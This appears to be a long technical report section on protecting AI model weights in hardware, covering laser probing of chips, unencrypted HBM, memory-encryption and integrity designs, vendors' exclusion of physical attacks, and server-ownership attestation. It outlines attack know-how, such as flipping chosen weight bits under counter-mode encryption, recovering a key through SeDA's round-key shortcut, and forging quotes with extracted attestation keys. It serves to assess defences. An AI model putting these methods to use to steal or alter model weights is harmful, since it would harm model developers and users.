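In most high-performance packages the die is mounted face down, so opening the package exposes the back of the silicon. Infrared light passes through silicon, and its reflection changes slightly as the transistors underneath switch. This lets an attacker read signals with a laser without touching any wires.

AMD has published several bulletins about such attacks on its FPGAs. *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* covers an attack on a path that carries a chip's decrypted configuration. AMD says the attacker needs unrestricted access to the back of the die and the kind of equipment manufacturers use to analyse failed chips. It recommends protective coatings and tamper-detecting enclosures for customers at high risk. In *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026), AMD acknowledges another attack through the back of chips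 in the same family.

In November 2026, AMD announced the Versal TR devices, which combine ordinary processor cores, configurable circuits and AI accelerators. To protect them from physical attacks, AMD bonds a second die full of sensors over the entire back of the main one, according to the announcement reprinted in TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. The device does not start if someone has removed or tampered with this second die.

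The devices also have improved detectors for voltage glitches, including glitches that hit two power supplies at once. Another new sensor monitors the ageing of memory cells to help protect cryptographic keys. It may be meant to counter attacks like one Lee and colleagues mention, in which a secret left an imprint in a chip's memory cells.

AMD expects to ship the first samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028, so independent researchers have not been able to test the protection. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the intended customers include defence, critical infrastructure and financial technology companies. Many of them now build their own protective enclosures, which makes their products more expensive and complicated.

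These are edge chips that perform at most 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and they cannot replace a data-centre GPU. Shielding the back of a die does not protect the wires on the circuit board, so a device that keeps its weights in external memory would still need to encrypt them.

### Memory inside the package

HBM's DRAM stacks sit next to the accelerator's die inside the package, and both rest on a base that contains the wires between them. Engineers call this base an interposer if it is made of silicon, but it is part of the product and unrelated to the interposer boards that attackers insert under memory modules.

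*Occamy* (2025) describes a research processor with two HBM stacks and memory wires that are 2.5 micrometres wide, less than 4.9 millimetres long and spaced 4.1 micrometres apart. About 17 of them would fit across a human hair 70 micrometres thick. The wires fill nearly all the space available, with grounded shields in the layers between. NVIDIA packages the B200 differently, but its wires are presumably similar in size.

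There are also many more of them than on a graphics card. An HBM stack like those in the B200 has 1,024 data wires, so eight stacks have 8,192, compared with 512 on the RTX PRO 6000. VentureBeat gives the memory bandwidth of a Blackwell data-centre GPU as about 8,000 GB per second, which means that each wire carries

8,000 × 8 / 8,192 ≈ 7.8 gigabits per second.

This is slower than the 28 gigabits per second on each of the graphics card's wires, so the main obstacle is reaching enough wires while the GPU is running, rather than speed. If the data is spread evenly, one wire carries only about 2 MB of a 16 GB model on each pass. The GPU fetches the same weights for every token, so an attacker could in principle read different wires on different passes.

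### Trusting HBM

NVIDIA appears to be among those who trust HBM as much as the die. Its white paper on its confidential GPUs, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), lists stopping interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as a goal but does not mention the HBM bus. Gu and colleagues also leave physical attacks on HBM out of their analysis.

If HBM holds plaintext, only the package keeps a physical attacker from the weights. Researchers agree that the H100 does not encrypt its HBM, but they give conflicting accounts of Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* states that the B100 introduced HBM encryption. Jain and colleagues (2026) say that both Hopper and Blackwell control which software may read the memory but store the weights there in plaintext. They argue that encrypting every access would slow the GPU too much.

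NVIDIA's white paper leaves it unclear whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. It describes encryption between GPUs as an addition in Blackwell but does not describe HBM encryption. It refers to keys "used to encrypt and decrypt the virtual machine and GPU memories", though this may only mean data on its way in and out. *Confidential LLM Inference* could not test for HBM encryption on the B100 because no cloud provider offered the chip's confidential mode at the time of publication. Until NVIDIA documents such a feature, a developer should probably assume that the weights in HBM are in plaintext.

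### Attempts to reach the wires

No one appears to have publicly reported reading the HBM of a working accelerator with a physical probe. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called TunnelS that copied HBM contents at high speed, but it used a modified driver and idle time on the PCIe link.

The closest physical experiments involved FPGAs made of several dies on a silicon base, a construction similar to HBM's. In *Evaluating Vulnerability of Chiplet-Based Systems to Contactless Probing Techniques* (2024), Deric, Mitard and colleagues used a laser to read signals travelling between the dies of an AMD VU9P. They presented this as the first laser probing attack on such a chip.

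*Probing Attacks Against Chiplets* used a laser to probe the circuits that drive the wires between dies. These circuits were easier to probe than points deeper inside a die, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering. They are probably larger because they have to push a signal along a longer wire. Connections between dies may therefore be the weakest point in a package once someone has opened it.

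The researchers also tested sensors that detect a probe by the delay it adds to a signal. A metal needle slows the signal noticeably, but the laser at full power changed the delay by 0.792 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), too little for the sensors to protect against it.

AMD confirmed a related weakness in its July 2025 *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices*. The chips treat the connections between their dies as internal and send the device's configuration over them unencrypted, so someone who takes the package apart and reaches those connections can read it. AMD believes a mitigation it has published protects against this attack. HBM connections would have the same weakness if the memory is unencrypted.

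Repeating either experiment on a data-centre GPU would be much harder. A configuration is small and an attacker can make the chip load it repeatedly, whereas a model takes up gigabytes. The GPU also has to keep running while the attacker reads it. A B200 can draw about 1,000 watts, and the cooler it needs would block the laser.

### Plans to encrypt it

At least one chip, AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2, combines memory inside the package with memory encryption, according to a ServeTheHome (2026) report from the Hot Chips conference. ServeTheHome also reports that the encryption uses counters to stop an attacker from replaying old data. But the chip uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory that is much slower than HBM.

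NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents the Rubin architecture as its third generation of confidential computing, but NVIDIA does not appear to have stated publicly whether Rubin encrypts its HBM. Encrypting the HBM would take much faster hardware than encrypting the link to the host, because Rubin's HBM has about 86 times the bandwidth of its PCIe link.

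## Encrypting and checking an accelerator's memory

Designers of an accelerator whose memory sits outside its package have to assume that someone can read that memory, change it or put back old contents. Intel's original SGX protected a processor's memory against all three, and the same method would work for an accelerator. However, it would slow the accelerator down, because it adds traffic to the memory bus, which often already limits how fast a neural network runs.

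### A new pad for every write

In counter-mode encryption, the chip does not put the data itself through the cipher. It encrypts the block's address together with a version number, which goes up each time the chip writes to that address. The output is a pad, a string of random-looking bits that the chip combines with the data:

pad = AES(key, address, version number)

ciphertext = data ⊕ pad

AES is a standard cipher, and ⊕ gives a 1 wherever two bits differ. Combining the ciphertext with the same pad restores the data. For example, if the data is 0110 and the pad is 1011, the ciphertext is 1101, and 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110.

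Writing the same value twice now produces different ciphertext, so an attacker cannot build the kind of dictionary that TEE.fail relied on. The chip can also calculate the pad while it waits for the data from DRAM, which hides most of the delay. Hua, Umar and colleagues (2022) note in *MGX* that the version numbers can be public because nobody can calculate the pad without the key.

The chip must never use a pad twice. If it did, the pads would cancel when an attacker combined the two ciphertexts:

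(data₁ ⊕ pad) ⊕ (data₂ ⊕ pad) = data₁ ⊕ data₂

If the first block was all zeros, which can easily happen after ReLU, the attacker could read the second one directly.

Counter-mode encryption also makes precise tampering easy. If an attacker flips the first bit of the ciphertext 1101, it becomes 0101, which decrypts to 1110, the original data with its first bit flipped. An attacker who knew the position of a 16-bit weight of 0.5 could turn it into 32,768 by flipping one bit, without needing the key. With the encryption that Intel uses for server memory, the same change would turn the data into noise.

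### Codes, counters and a tree

To detect tampering, the chip stores a message authentication code with each block. This is a short value that only someone with the chip's key can calculate:

code = H(key, ciphertext, address, version number)

H is a function whose result changes unpredictably when any of its inputs changes. When the chip reads the block back, it calculates the code again and compares it with the stored one. Because the inputs include the block's address and version number, the check fails if an attacker moves a valid block to another address or replaces it with an old copy. An attacker who guesses an 8-byte code has one chance in 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) of being right. The check detects changes however they were made, including by flipping bits in DRAM with electromagnetic pulses or lasers, which Lee and colleagues list as another threat to off-chip memory.

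But the chip needs the correct version number for this check. A general-purpose processor may write to any address at any time, so it keeps a separate number for every block. Dividing 16 GB of memory into 64-byte blocks requires 250 million numbers, which take up 2 GB at 8 bytes each, about ten times what fits on the RTX PRO 6000's die. The version numbers therefore have to go into DRAM too, where an attacker can restore an old number along with the old data and its code. The check then passes because all three match.

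A hash tree prevents this. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the MGX paper, compares its scheme with an Intel design in which each 64-byte block holds eight version numbers and a code that covers them. Each of these nine values takes 56 bits, so together they fill 504 of the block's 512 bits. The block has its own version number one level up, which the chip raises whenever it changes the block. Those numbers are also stored eight to a block, and so on up to the root, which stays on the chip.

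When the chip reads a block of data, it checks the block's version number against the level above, then that level against the next, until it reaches a number it already holds on the die. To pass these checks, an attacker who restores an old block would also have to restore every number above it, including the one on the die.

Four levels of the tree cover 128 MB, and the RTX PRO 6000's 96 GB would need eight. The encrypted PCIe link to a confidential GPU doesn't need a tree because messages arrive in order and both ends can count them. Memory is harder to protect because the chip may access any block again after any length of time.

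### The cost in bandwidth

An 8-byte code and an 8-byte version number for each 64-byte block add

(8 + 8) / 64 = 25%

to the data that the chip has to store and move. Each level of the tree is an eighth the size of the one below, so together they add about another 2%. If bandwidth alone limits the speed, the extra 25% reduces the RTX PRO 6000's maximum of 112 passes per second through a 16 GB model to

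112 / 1.25 ≈ 90.

Ordinary processors avoid much of this overhead by keeping recently used version numbers in a cache. *SEALing Neural Network Models in Secure Deep Learning Accelerators* (Zuo, Hua and colleagues, 2020) puts the slowdown from counter-mode encryption on such processors at about 5%. A cache helps an accelerator much less, because the chip reads the rest of the model before it needs the same weight again, and by then the cache has discarded that weight's version number.

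In simulations, Hua and colleagues found that the standard method increased memory traffic by 36% on average for inference. *SeDA* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported an increase of 28–30% and a slowdown of 21–22%. The slowdown depends on how much spare bandwidth the accelerator has. In the MgX experiments, it was much larger with one memory channel than with two or four. A language model that serves one user at a time is probably close to the worst case, since it spends most of its time fetching weights.

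The encryption circuits can be a bottleneck too. Zuo and colleagues simulated a GPU with one AES engine for each of its six memory controllers. Each engine could process about 8 GB per second, for a total of about 48 GB per second, while graphics memory of the time delivered at least 160. The GPU completed 45–54% fewer instructions per cycle on matrix multiplication than without encryption.

Zuo and colleagues thought that more engines would take up too much of the chip, but Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) later calculated in *GuardNN* that 344 very small engines could keep up with the memory of Google's first TPU while adding only 0.3% to its area and 1.8% to its power consumption. The RTX PRO 6000 has about 53 times that TPU's bandwidth. Scaling up their figures gives roughly 57 square millimetres and 70 watts in the old 28-nanometre process they assumed, and a current process should need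 much less of both. Encrypting fast graphics memory therefore looks feasible, though it would take a lot of chip area and power.

### Encrypting only part of the model

Zuo and colleagues' solution, SEAL, reduces the amount of data to encrypt. It ranks a network's weights by importance and leaves the least important in plaintext, along with the corresponding parts of the intermediate results. It also stores each counter in the same line of memory as its data, so the chip does not have to fetch the counter separately. On a simulated GPU running three image classifiers, SEAL completed 5–7% fewer instructions per cycle than a GPU without encryption.

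Zuo and colleagues consider only an attacker who listens on the memory bus to steal the model or craft adversarial examples. They leave out tampering, arguing that designers can add a hash tree separately, but the tree would bring back much of the traffic that SEAL saves.

Even against theft, partial encryption offers weaker assurance than full encryption. To read a fully encrypted model, an attacker has to break AES or obtain the key. SEAL's protection depends on how much an attacker can do with the exposed weights. Zuo and colleagues chose the share to encrypt by testing how well an attacker could copy the model or fool it, and they judged the result as secure as full encryption. But they could test only the attacks they tried, and better ones may follow. A year later, in DeepFreeze, Won and colleagues found that an accurate copy was much easier to train from damaged weights than from the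 architecture alone. The weights SEAL leaves exposed could help an attacker in a similar way.

If the developer adapted a public model, an attacker could also use the exposed weights to identify the original, which would provide approximate values for the encrypted weights. The unencrypted intermediate results are computed from users' inputs, so they may reveal something about a photograph or a medical scan even if they reveal little about the model. Zuo and colleagues do not list protecting users' privacy among their goals.

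Low-ranked weights also need protection from tampering, because the ranking measures only the harm from losing a weight's current value and doesn't account for what an attacker might put in its place. A weight of 0.01 may hardly affect the output, but an attacker who can write to memory could replace it with a number in the thousands.

### Version numbers from the schedule

MGX encrypts everything and gets rid of the stored version numbers instead. During inference, the weights never change. For a 16 GB model, the standard method would store 250 million version numbers for the weights that all have the same value, and a single number on the chip would do. Intermediate results do change, but on a schedule that the accelerator knows in advance. If each layer writes its output once, the chip can combine the number of the input with the number of the layer:

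| Data | Version number |
|---|---|
| Weights | 1, until someone loads a new model |
| Output of layer 1 for input 41 | 41-1 |
| Output of layer 2 for input 41 | 41-2 |
| Output of layer 1 for input 42 | 42-1 |

When layer 2 starts work on input 42, the chip checks the data it reads against version number 42-1. If an attacker has put back the data from 41-1, the code does not match. When a layer writes partial results several times, the chip adds one to the version number each time. An attacker can't tamper with these numbers because they never leave the chip, so the chip needs no tree to protect them. A network with 127 layers needs only 1 KB of on-chip memory to store the version numbers.

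The codes still go to DRAM, but MGX uses one for each 512 bytes, since accelerators move data in large pieces. That adds

8 / 512 ≈ 1.6%,

which would leave the RTX PRO 6000 with about 110 passes per second. Recommendation systems are an exception. They look up small, scattered entries in large tables, so the tables still need a code for every 64 bytes.

Hua and colleagues simulated a data-centre chip based on Google's first TPU and an edge chip similar to one of Samsung's. Compared with no protection, MGX slowed inference by 3.2% and training by 4.7% on average. Using only one of its two changes slowed inference more: by 8% with the calculated version numbers and by 16% with the larger blocks. *SeDA*, from a different group, provides a partial check. It also used simulations and found that MGX slowed inference by 2.9–4.3%.

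MGX requires trust in the accelerator, in the program that calculates the version numbers, and in a TEE on the host. A mistake in that program could make it reuse a pad and expose data. The host is also vulnerable, as TEE.fail and DDRop showed.

### An accelerator that does not trust its host

GuardNN, from the same four researchers, removes the need to trust the host. Each accelerator has its own private key, and a remote user sets up an encrypted connection directly to the chip to send it weights and inputs. The chip decrypts them internally and encrypts them again under a different key before storing them in DRAM. The host still decides which operations to run and when, so a malicious host can ruin the calculation, but it can't read private data because the chip has no instruction that outputs it in plaintext.

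An attacker who broke into the host's memory would therefore find only ciphertext. However, the host cannot prepare the inputs either, so the user has to prepare them or the accelerator needs instructions for doing so. That works for resizing an image, but a chatbot's server does much more with its users' text.

Calculating version numbers is harder when the host controls the schedule. The accelerator counts its own writes, so the host cannot make it reuse a pad. For reads, the host supplies the expected version number. A wrong number normally produces nonsense, but the host could supply an old number together with the matching old data. The user has to detect this afterwards. In the mode with integrity protection, the chip signs a record of its instructions along with the weights, input and output. The user could also use this record to detect that the host had loaded an outdated model from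 disk, which memory protection alone cannot prevent.

Hua and colleagues built an FPGA prototype that encrypts memory but doesn't check its integrity. It ran four image classifiers 0.2–3.1% slower than the unprotected accelerator, and adding a fourth AES engine reduced the largest slowdown to 1.9%. They tested integrity protection only in simulation. The paper's text gives the average inference overhead of this protection as 1.05%, but that is probably a mistake for a factor of 1.05, or 5%, which the comparison table lists for one of the networks.

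Some researchers argue that encryption is enough for users who only want privacy, because the chip never outputs secrets whatever its memory contains. This seems right, but users who rely on the chip's answers also need authentication codes to detect tampering, since counter-mode encryption lets an attacker flip chosen bits in the decrypted data.

### Fewer codes, or hidden ones

With the version numbers gone, the codes account for most of the remaining traffic. SeDA, by Xuan and colleagues, combines the codes of all the blocks in a layer into one, which is small enough to keep on the chip. As the accelerator reads a layer, it calculates each block's code, combines the codes with XOR and compares the result with the stored value. XOR gives the same result in any order, so an attacker could shuffle the blocks undetected if SeDA didn't include each block's position when calculating its code.

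In simulations, SeDA added at most 0.12% to memory traffic and slowed the accelerator by less than 1%. However, the chip discovers tampering only after it has read the whole layer, so it has to hold back any results until then. The simulated server chip had 20 GB per second of memory bandwidth, about a ninetieth of the RTX PRO 6000's.

SeDA also saves chip area with a shortcut that looks unsafe. AES expands its key into a series of round keys. SeDA runs the cipher once per block, rather than once per 16-byte segment, and combines the resulting pad with a different round key for each segment. An attacker who knows the contents of two neighbouring segments can work out both pads, and combining them leaves only the difference between two round keys. AES derives each round key from the previous one in simple steps, so this difference is enough to calculate the encryption key. Attackers often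 know some of the contents, such as runs of zeros or the weights of a public model. Xuan and colleagues nevertheless describe the round keys as inherently secure. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the shortcut in their follow-up design. Running the cipher for each segment would fix the problem but need more circuitry.

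*SILK* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) hides most of the check values inside the weights. When a developer compresses a model to 4 bits per weight, rounding already changes every weight slightly. SILK divides the weights into groups of 512 and flips the lowest bit of a few weights in each group, so that the group's lowest bits together satisfy a secret 36-bit test. The software then adjusts later weights to compensate for the error. Each test depends on the earlier groups, so an attacker can't swap or reorder them. A separate 16-byte code for every 8 KB adds only 0.2% to the size of the weights.

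The accelerator can start calculating once a group and the one after it have passed, but no result leaves the chip until the full code matches. In a simulation of the circuit with a small language model, SILK added 0.41% to the running time, compared with 1.95% for a similar scheme with separate codes. The models' error in predicting text, by the standard measure, rose by less than 0.4% on average. SILK also protects the cache where a language model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, which MGX's tests did not cover.

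SILK does not encrypt anything, so a thief could still read the whole model. Qi and colleagues list physical attacks as out of scope, but they assume an attacker who can change, reorder and replay data in memory or on the wires. An interposer can do this, so the exclusion presumably refers to attacks on the chip itself.

### Memory that does its own arithmetic

In all these designs, only the processor or accelerator computes. Some researchers want DRAM to do some of the computation so that less data has to move. But memory without the key can't compute on ordinary ciphertext.

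In *YAVIN* (Fang, Tegge and colleagues, 2026), the DRAM chip derives its own private key from tiny manufacturing differences between its cells. The processor and the chip agree on a shared secret over the bus, using a method meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Either side can then decrypt data, work on it and encrypt the result. Everything on the bus is encrypted and carries an authentication code.

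YAVIN therefore protects against an interposer but requires a trusted memory chip, whereas the other integrity designs are built to withstand a hostile one. Plaintext exists briefly inside the DRAM during calculations. Fang and colleagues limit this exposure by decrypting only some of each number's bits at a time. The overhead was 34% for language models with 8-bit integers and 9.3% with 32-bit integers, compared with the same in-memory calculations on plaintext. These figures are not comparable with the others because YAVIN encrypts using the DRAM's own cells rather than dedicated circuits.

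### Testing the designs against each attack

| Design | Hardware | Reported overhead | Theft from the bus | Alteration | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, counters and a tree | Simulated | 21–22% | Prevents | Detects | Detects |
| SEAL | Simulated | 5–7% | Partly prevents | No protection | No protection |
| GuardNN, encryption only | FPGA | 0.2–3.1% | Prevents | No protection | No protection |
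| GuardNN with integrity | Simulated | About 5% | Prevents | Detects | Detects if the user checks the record |
| MGX | Simulated | 3.2% | Prevents | Detects | Detects |
| SeDA | Simulated | Under 1% | Doubtful | Detects | Detects |
| SILK | Simulated | 0.41% in one test | No protection | Detects | Detects |
| YAVIN | Proposed DRAM design | 9.3–34% | Prevents | Detects | Intended to detect |

None of these schemes hides the addresses the accelerator uses, so an attacker could still infer a network's structure from its memory traffic. GuardNN treats the structure as public. Hua and colleagues say that a fixed access pattern reveals nothing about the inputs or weights, but in accelerators that skip zeros, the pattern varies with the data. MGX supports those accelerators too but leaves this leak open, even though three of its four designers had exploited it in their 2018 attack. Closing it would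 also require fixed-rate traffic or an ORAM.

None of them prevents denial of service either, and SILK may make it easier. SILK stops accepting a key after 64 failed checks to prevent attackers from guessing codes, but someone with an interposer could cause those failures on purpose.

### What manufacturers sell

No manufacturer appears to have documented an AI accelerator that checks both the integrity and the freshness of its memory. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs come closest in purpose, but they rely on the package to protect their HBM from physical attacks. AMD's Versal Premium Gen 2 is closer technically because it encrypts its memory and uses counters against replay, but AMD sells it as a configurable chip rather than an AI accelerator.

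MGX avoids the tree that Intel left out of its server processors, but only for a chip whose schedule is known in advance. A GPU runs whatever programs its users write, and a server for language models constantly moves different users' data in and out of memory. Software could supply the version numbers instead, as in SoftVN, an earlier design that Xuan and colleagues mention in their 2026 paper. The compiler or serving program would then have to avoid ever repeating a version number for the same address, because a single repeat would reuse an encryption pad.

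## Vendors' exclusion of physical attacks and proof of who holds the machine

Intel and AMD responded to the 2025 interposer attacks by citing their threat models, which define the attackers a product is meant to resist. Neither threat model covers an attacker who attaches hardware to the memory bus.

AMD published *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) on the day researchers disclosed TEE.fail, and wrote that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD took the same position on redirecting memory addresses, the method used in Battering RAM.

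Intel declined to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, explaining that its server memory encryption was never meant to stop such attacks. Its engineers had written this in 2021. In its announcement about *TEE.fail*, Intel said the new attack did not change this position. DDRop followed in September 2026. It is a form of replay, which Intel had already excluded in its 2025 statement.

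NVIDIA's white paper on confidential GPUs lists stopping interposers on PCIe and DDR memory as a goal. But the DDR memory belongs to the host, so its protection depends on Intel's or AMD's encryption. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's paper might therefore expect a protection that Intel and AMD say they do not provide.

### Protection from the operator

Vendors that exclude physical attacks rely on data centres to keep attackers away from the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric checks, constant surveillance and six layers of access control at Google's sites. To attach an interposer there, someone would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and retrieve the data, and other people would probably notice. TEEs are designed to stop attackers who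 break in through software, which requires no physical access.

Researchers reply that customers are paying for protection from the operator, who employs the guards. De Meulemeester and colleagues write that confidential computing is meant to protect data "even from the cloud provider". KU Leuven describes the same promise and says it does not fully hold in practice. The blog Schneier on Security also supports the researchers' position.

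Much of the disagreement is about which attacker the customer fears. A TEE still helps a customer who trusts the cloud company as a whole but worries about hackers, other customers or a remote administrator. It offers much less to a customer who thinks the company itself might attack. The vendors did publish the limits of their products, but "even the provider can't see your data" overstates the protection.

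Dionna Glaze, who did much of the work to open Google's server firmware to inspection before moving to Apple, called removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. In remarks that *Physical integrity* quotes, Glaze argued that the technology's real purpose is to make it too expensive to force a provider to disclose customers' data. Glaze believed a provider would not order its staff to steal from customers, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business. This argument is good for a company with billions of dollars of reputation to lose, but it hardly applies to an unknown person with one server.

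### Clouds, open networks and customers' devices

Flashbots, which runs TEE services for blockchains, says in *Mind the Gap* that the lack of physical protection barely matters for a company that rents from one large provider, because the company has a contract and can sue. Contracts work less well when several organisations share a machine and do not trust whoever runs it. Flashbots gives the example of a group of health institutes building AI models from patient data.

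Anyone whose server passes attestation can join an open network. The owner may be anonymous and may compete with the users whose data the server handles. WireTap's researchers recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary participants as trusted nodes. According to *Physical integrity*, every network that published a response to the attacks either already had extra admission controls or added them.

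Adding more operators makes a network's answers more reliable but its secrets less safe. Suppose 20 independent operators each have a 1% chance of being dishonest. If they all run the same calculation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result. But if they all hold the same private data, the chance that at least one can leak it is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%.

When a customer has the device, its owner is the most likely attacker, so proving who owns it doesn't help the company whose model it runs. That company depends on the hardware's built-in protection, which can change after the sale. Roach (2026), in *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs*, reports that a firmware update quietly removed memory encryption from some of AMD's consumer processors. AMD promised to restore it in July 2026 after users objected.

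Some manufacturers design hardware to resist a hostile owner. AMD excludes physical attacks from the threat model for its servers' TEE, but it is building Versal devices to resist them (Amir, 2026, *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*).

Darkbloom, a project from Eigen Labs, runs AI models for other people on privately owned Macs, so it has the problems of both open networks and customers' devices. Apple's security chip holds its keys, but the operating system provides the isolation, without hardware memory encryption. *Physical integrity* compares the strength of this isolation to that of a hardened Linux container, an ordinary software boundary.

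### A signed statement of ownership

A TDX quote identifies the processor and the software but not the building they are in. A server in a garage can produce the same quote as one in a guarded data centre. Intel's proposed remedy is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a statement signed by the operator that a particular server belongs to a named owner. Flashbots and Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, describe how it works:

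1. Each processor has a permanent identifier. The server generates another identifier, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), when it first starts.
2. The operator keeps an inventory of its processors' permanent identifiers. A manifest signed by Intel links those processors to the server's PIID.
3. The operator signs a statement that the server with this PIID belongs to a named owner, such as a cloud company, between two dates.
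4. When a customer asks for attestation, the server's evidence includes its PIID.
5. The customer's verification software compares this PIID with the one in the statement, checks the signature and dates, and shows the customer the owner's name.

The customer still has to decide whether to trust that owner. Intel does not sign the statements, and Bronk and colleagues at Intel leave customers to decide which signers to accept. The signer and the owner may be different organisations, so a customer who wants them to match has to check both names.

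POE would stop an attacker who extracts an attestation key from their own server, as in TEE.fail. The attacker can forge the rest of a quote but not the PIID, which is in a certificate signed by Intel, and no reputable cloud company will have endorsed that PIID. The same check would expose someone using DDRop on a server at home.

The statement covers the host computer but not its GPU. It would still help against the attack in TEE.fail that used a borrowed GPU report, because that attack depended on a forged host quote.

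*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a more elaborate method called Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA). It uses the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records which software the machine loaded at start-up. The TPM holds a signing key that works only if those records match an approved state. The confidential virtual machine puts a fingerprint of this key in its attestation report. The customer sends fresh random numbers to the TPM and the virtual machine, and checks that the two signed answers match on the software and refer to the same key.

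DCEA can reveal altered host software, which POE does not examine. In a bare-metal deployment, where the customer rents a whole server, DCEA is meant to catch an attacker who runs the virtual machine at home and forwards the TPM requests to a real cloud server. But it assumes that the processor's attestation key is safe. An attacker who had extracted such a key might forge a report containing the fingerprint of a TPM key on a server they had rented. Also checking the identifier in Intel's certificate would prevent this.

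A customer could also estimate a machine's location, an approach that Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* (2025) mentions as an alternative to cryptographic proof. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 1 millisecond came from at most

200 × 1 / 2 = 100 km away.

That could rule out a machine in another country, but not one in a garage near the data centre. An attacker with an extracted key could also answer from an ordinary rented server inside the data centre.

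### What customers can check now

Google already offers a custody check for its TDX virtual machines. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, each quote comes with a certificate containing an identifier for the physical host. The customer looks up the identifier in a public registry, which gives the host's location and when Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates. A separate check compares the customer's project, zone and virtual machine number with a fingerprint in the quote, so that nobody can substitute a quote from another customer's machine.

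Flashbots has added the registry check, which takes only one web request, to its verification software. Flashbots would prefer POE because any hosting company could adopt it, whereas Google's registry covers only Google.

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro | Amazon | In use, but without a processor TEE |
| Azure confidential virtual machines | Microsoft | In use |
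| Google's host registry | Google | In use |
| Intel POE | Any operator the customer accepts | Draft format and an early tool |
| DCEA | The provider, through the server's TPM | Prototype on Google Cloud |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations | Human checks operating; later stages planned |

According to *Physical integrity*, Microsoft's signature shows that the virtual machine is running in Azure, but a layer of Microsoft's software sits beneath the customer's. Although Microsoft has published this layer's source code, customers cannot confirm that the running version matches it.

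POE is at an earlier stage. The July 2026 specification by Bronk and colleagues is a working draft that expires in January 2027. In *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post on Intel's forum, Benny_Intel announced the first version of a tool for operators that extracts the identifiers from a server's certificates and quotes. The post describes producing signed statements as part of the overall process but does not list it among this version's functions.

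Intel also plans to put the statement inside the quote, so customers receive both together. The Ritual engineer argues that hosting companies have little reason to build a system for separate statements until Intel does this. The engineer knew of no equivalent for AMD's SEV-SNP, though Flashbots thinks other manufacturers could adopt the design.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance records a server's hardware identifier in a registry after people verify that a particular provider controls the server. This does not require the operator's signature. zkVerify (2025), a member, says several members check and sign each entry, so no member can change the registry alone. However, checking processors one at a time is slow, and *Physical integrity* reports that the public could not yet search the registry.

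### Insiders, stolen servers and court orders

A server can be tampered with even if the statement of who owns it is true. A technician could install DDRop's board in an endorsed machine without changing the machine's PIID. A technician working with someone who controls the server's software could also extract the server's attestation key and use it to forge quotes carrying an identifier that the cloud company had endorsed. *Physical integrity* puts the time needed for TEE.fail at about 15 minutes.

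Stolen servers are a similar problem, because they keep their PIID until someone resets them. Flashbots adds that a dishonest operator could hand endorsed machines to an accomplice without resetting them. POE has no built-in way to cancel a single statement, so a stolen server's statement can stay valid until it expires. Intel's software sets the expiry date five years ahead by default, so if a server were stolen after one year, its statement could remain valid for four more. A 90-day period would reduce that to 90 days at most.

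An operator can cancel a statement early by revoking the certificate behind it, but this also cancels every other statement signed under that certificate. Resetting the server gives it a new PIID, so a buyer of old hardware doesn't inherit the endorsement. A reset may not stop an attacker who has already extracted the key, since they could keep using copies of the old certificate and statement until these expire or someone revokes them. An online registry such as Google's should be easier to correct, because customers consult it at the time of the check.

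Supply-chain tampering can happen before the operator takes custody. POE's inventory lists processors, so an altered memory module would not show up in it.

De Meulemeester and colleagues note that a government could also compel access. In the United States, a national security letter can demand records and forbid the recipient to tell the customer. *Physical integrity* counts more than 11,000 such letters in 2023. It suggests that demands to both the cloud company and the processor maker could defeat a TEE, but acknowledges that it is speculating that the maker keeps the necessary keys. Forcing a company to hand over keys or alter a server would probably require a different legal order, since these letters cover only certain records. In either case, the ownership statement would remain accurate because the same company would still own the server.

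### Inspections and sealed enclosures

An inspector can physically find things that checking a signature would not reveal, such as the board used in DDRop. An attacker using TEE.fail may remove the equipment before an inspector arrives, so the inspector would need other evidence, such as a broken tamper-evident seal, to know that anyone had opened the server.

A seal only shows that someone opened the machine, and by the time anyone inspects it, the attacker may already have the key. Hardware security modules, which banks use to hold cryptographic keys, can erase their secrets when someone opens them. A similar enclosure around a whole AI server would be harder to operate because technicians have to replace failed memory and fans. Customers would have to trust whoever is authorized to open and reseal it. They would also have to trust whoever inspects the seals, which is a reason to use inspectors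 from outside the operator's company.

Flashbots cites Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run Apple's larger AI models, as an example of one company controlling the hardware from manufacture to operation. This means fewer companies could tamper with a server, but Flashbots notes that outsiders cannot independently verify the process.

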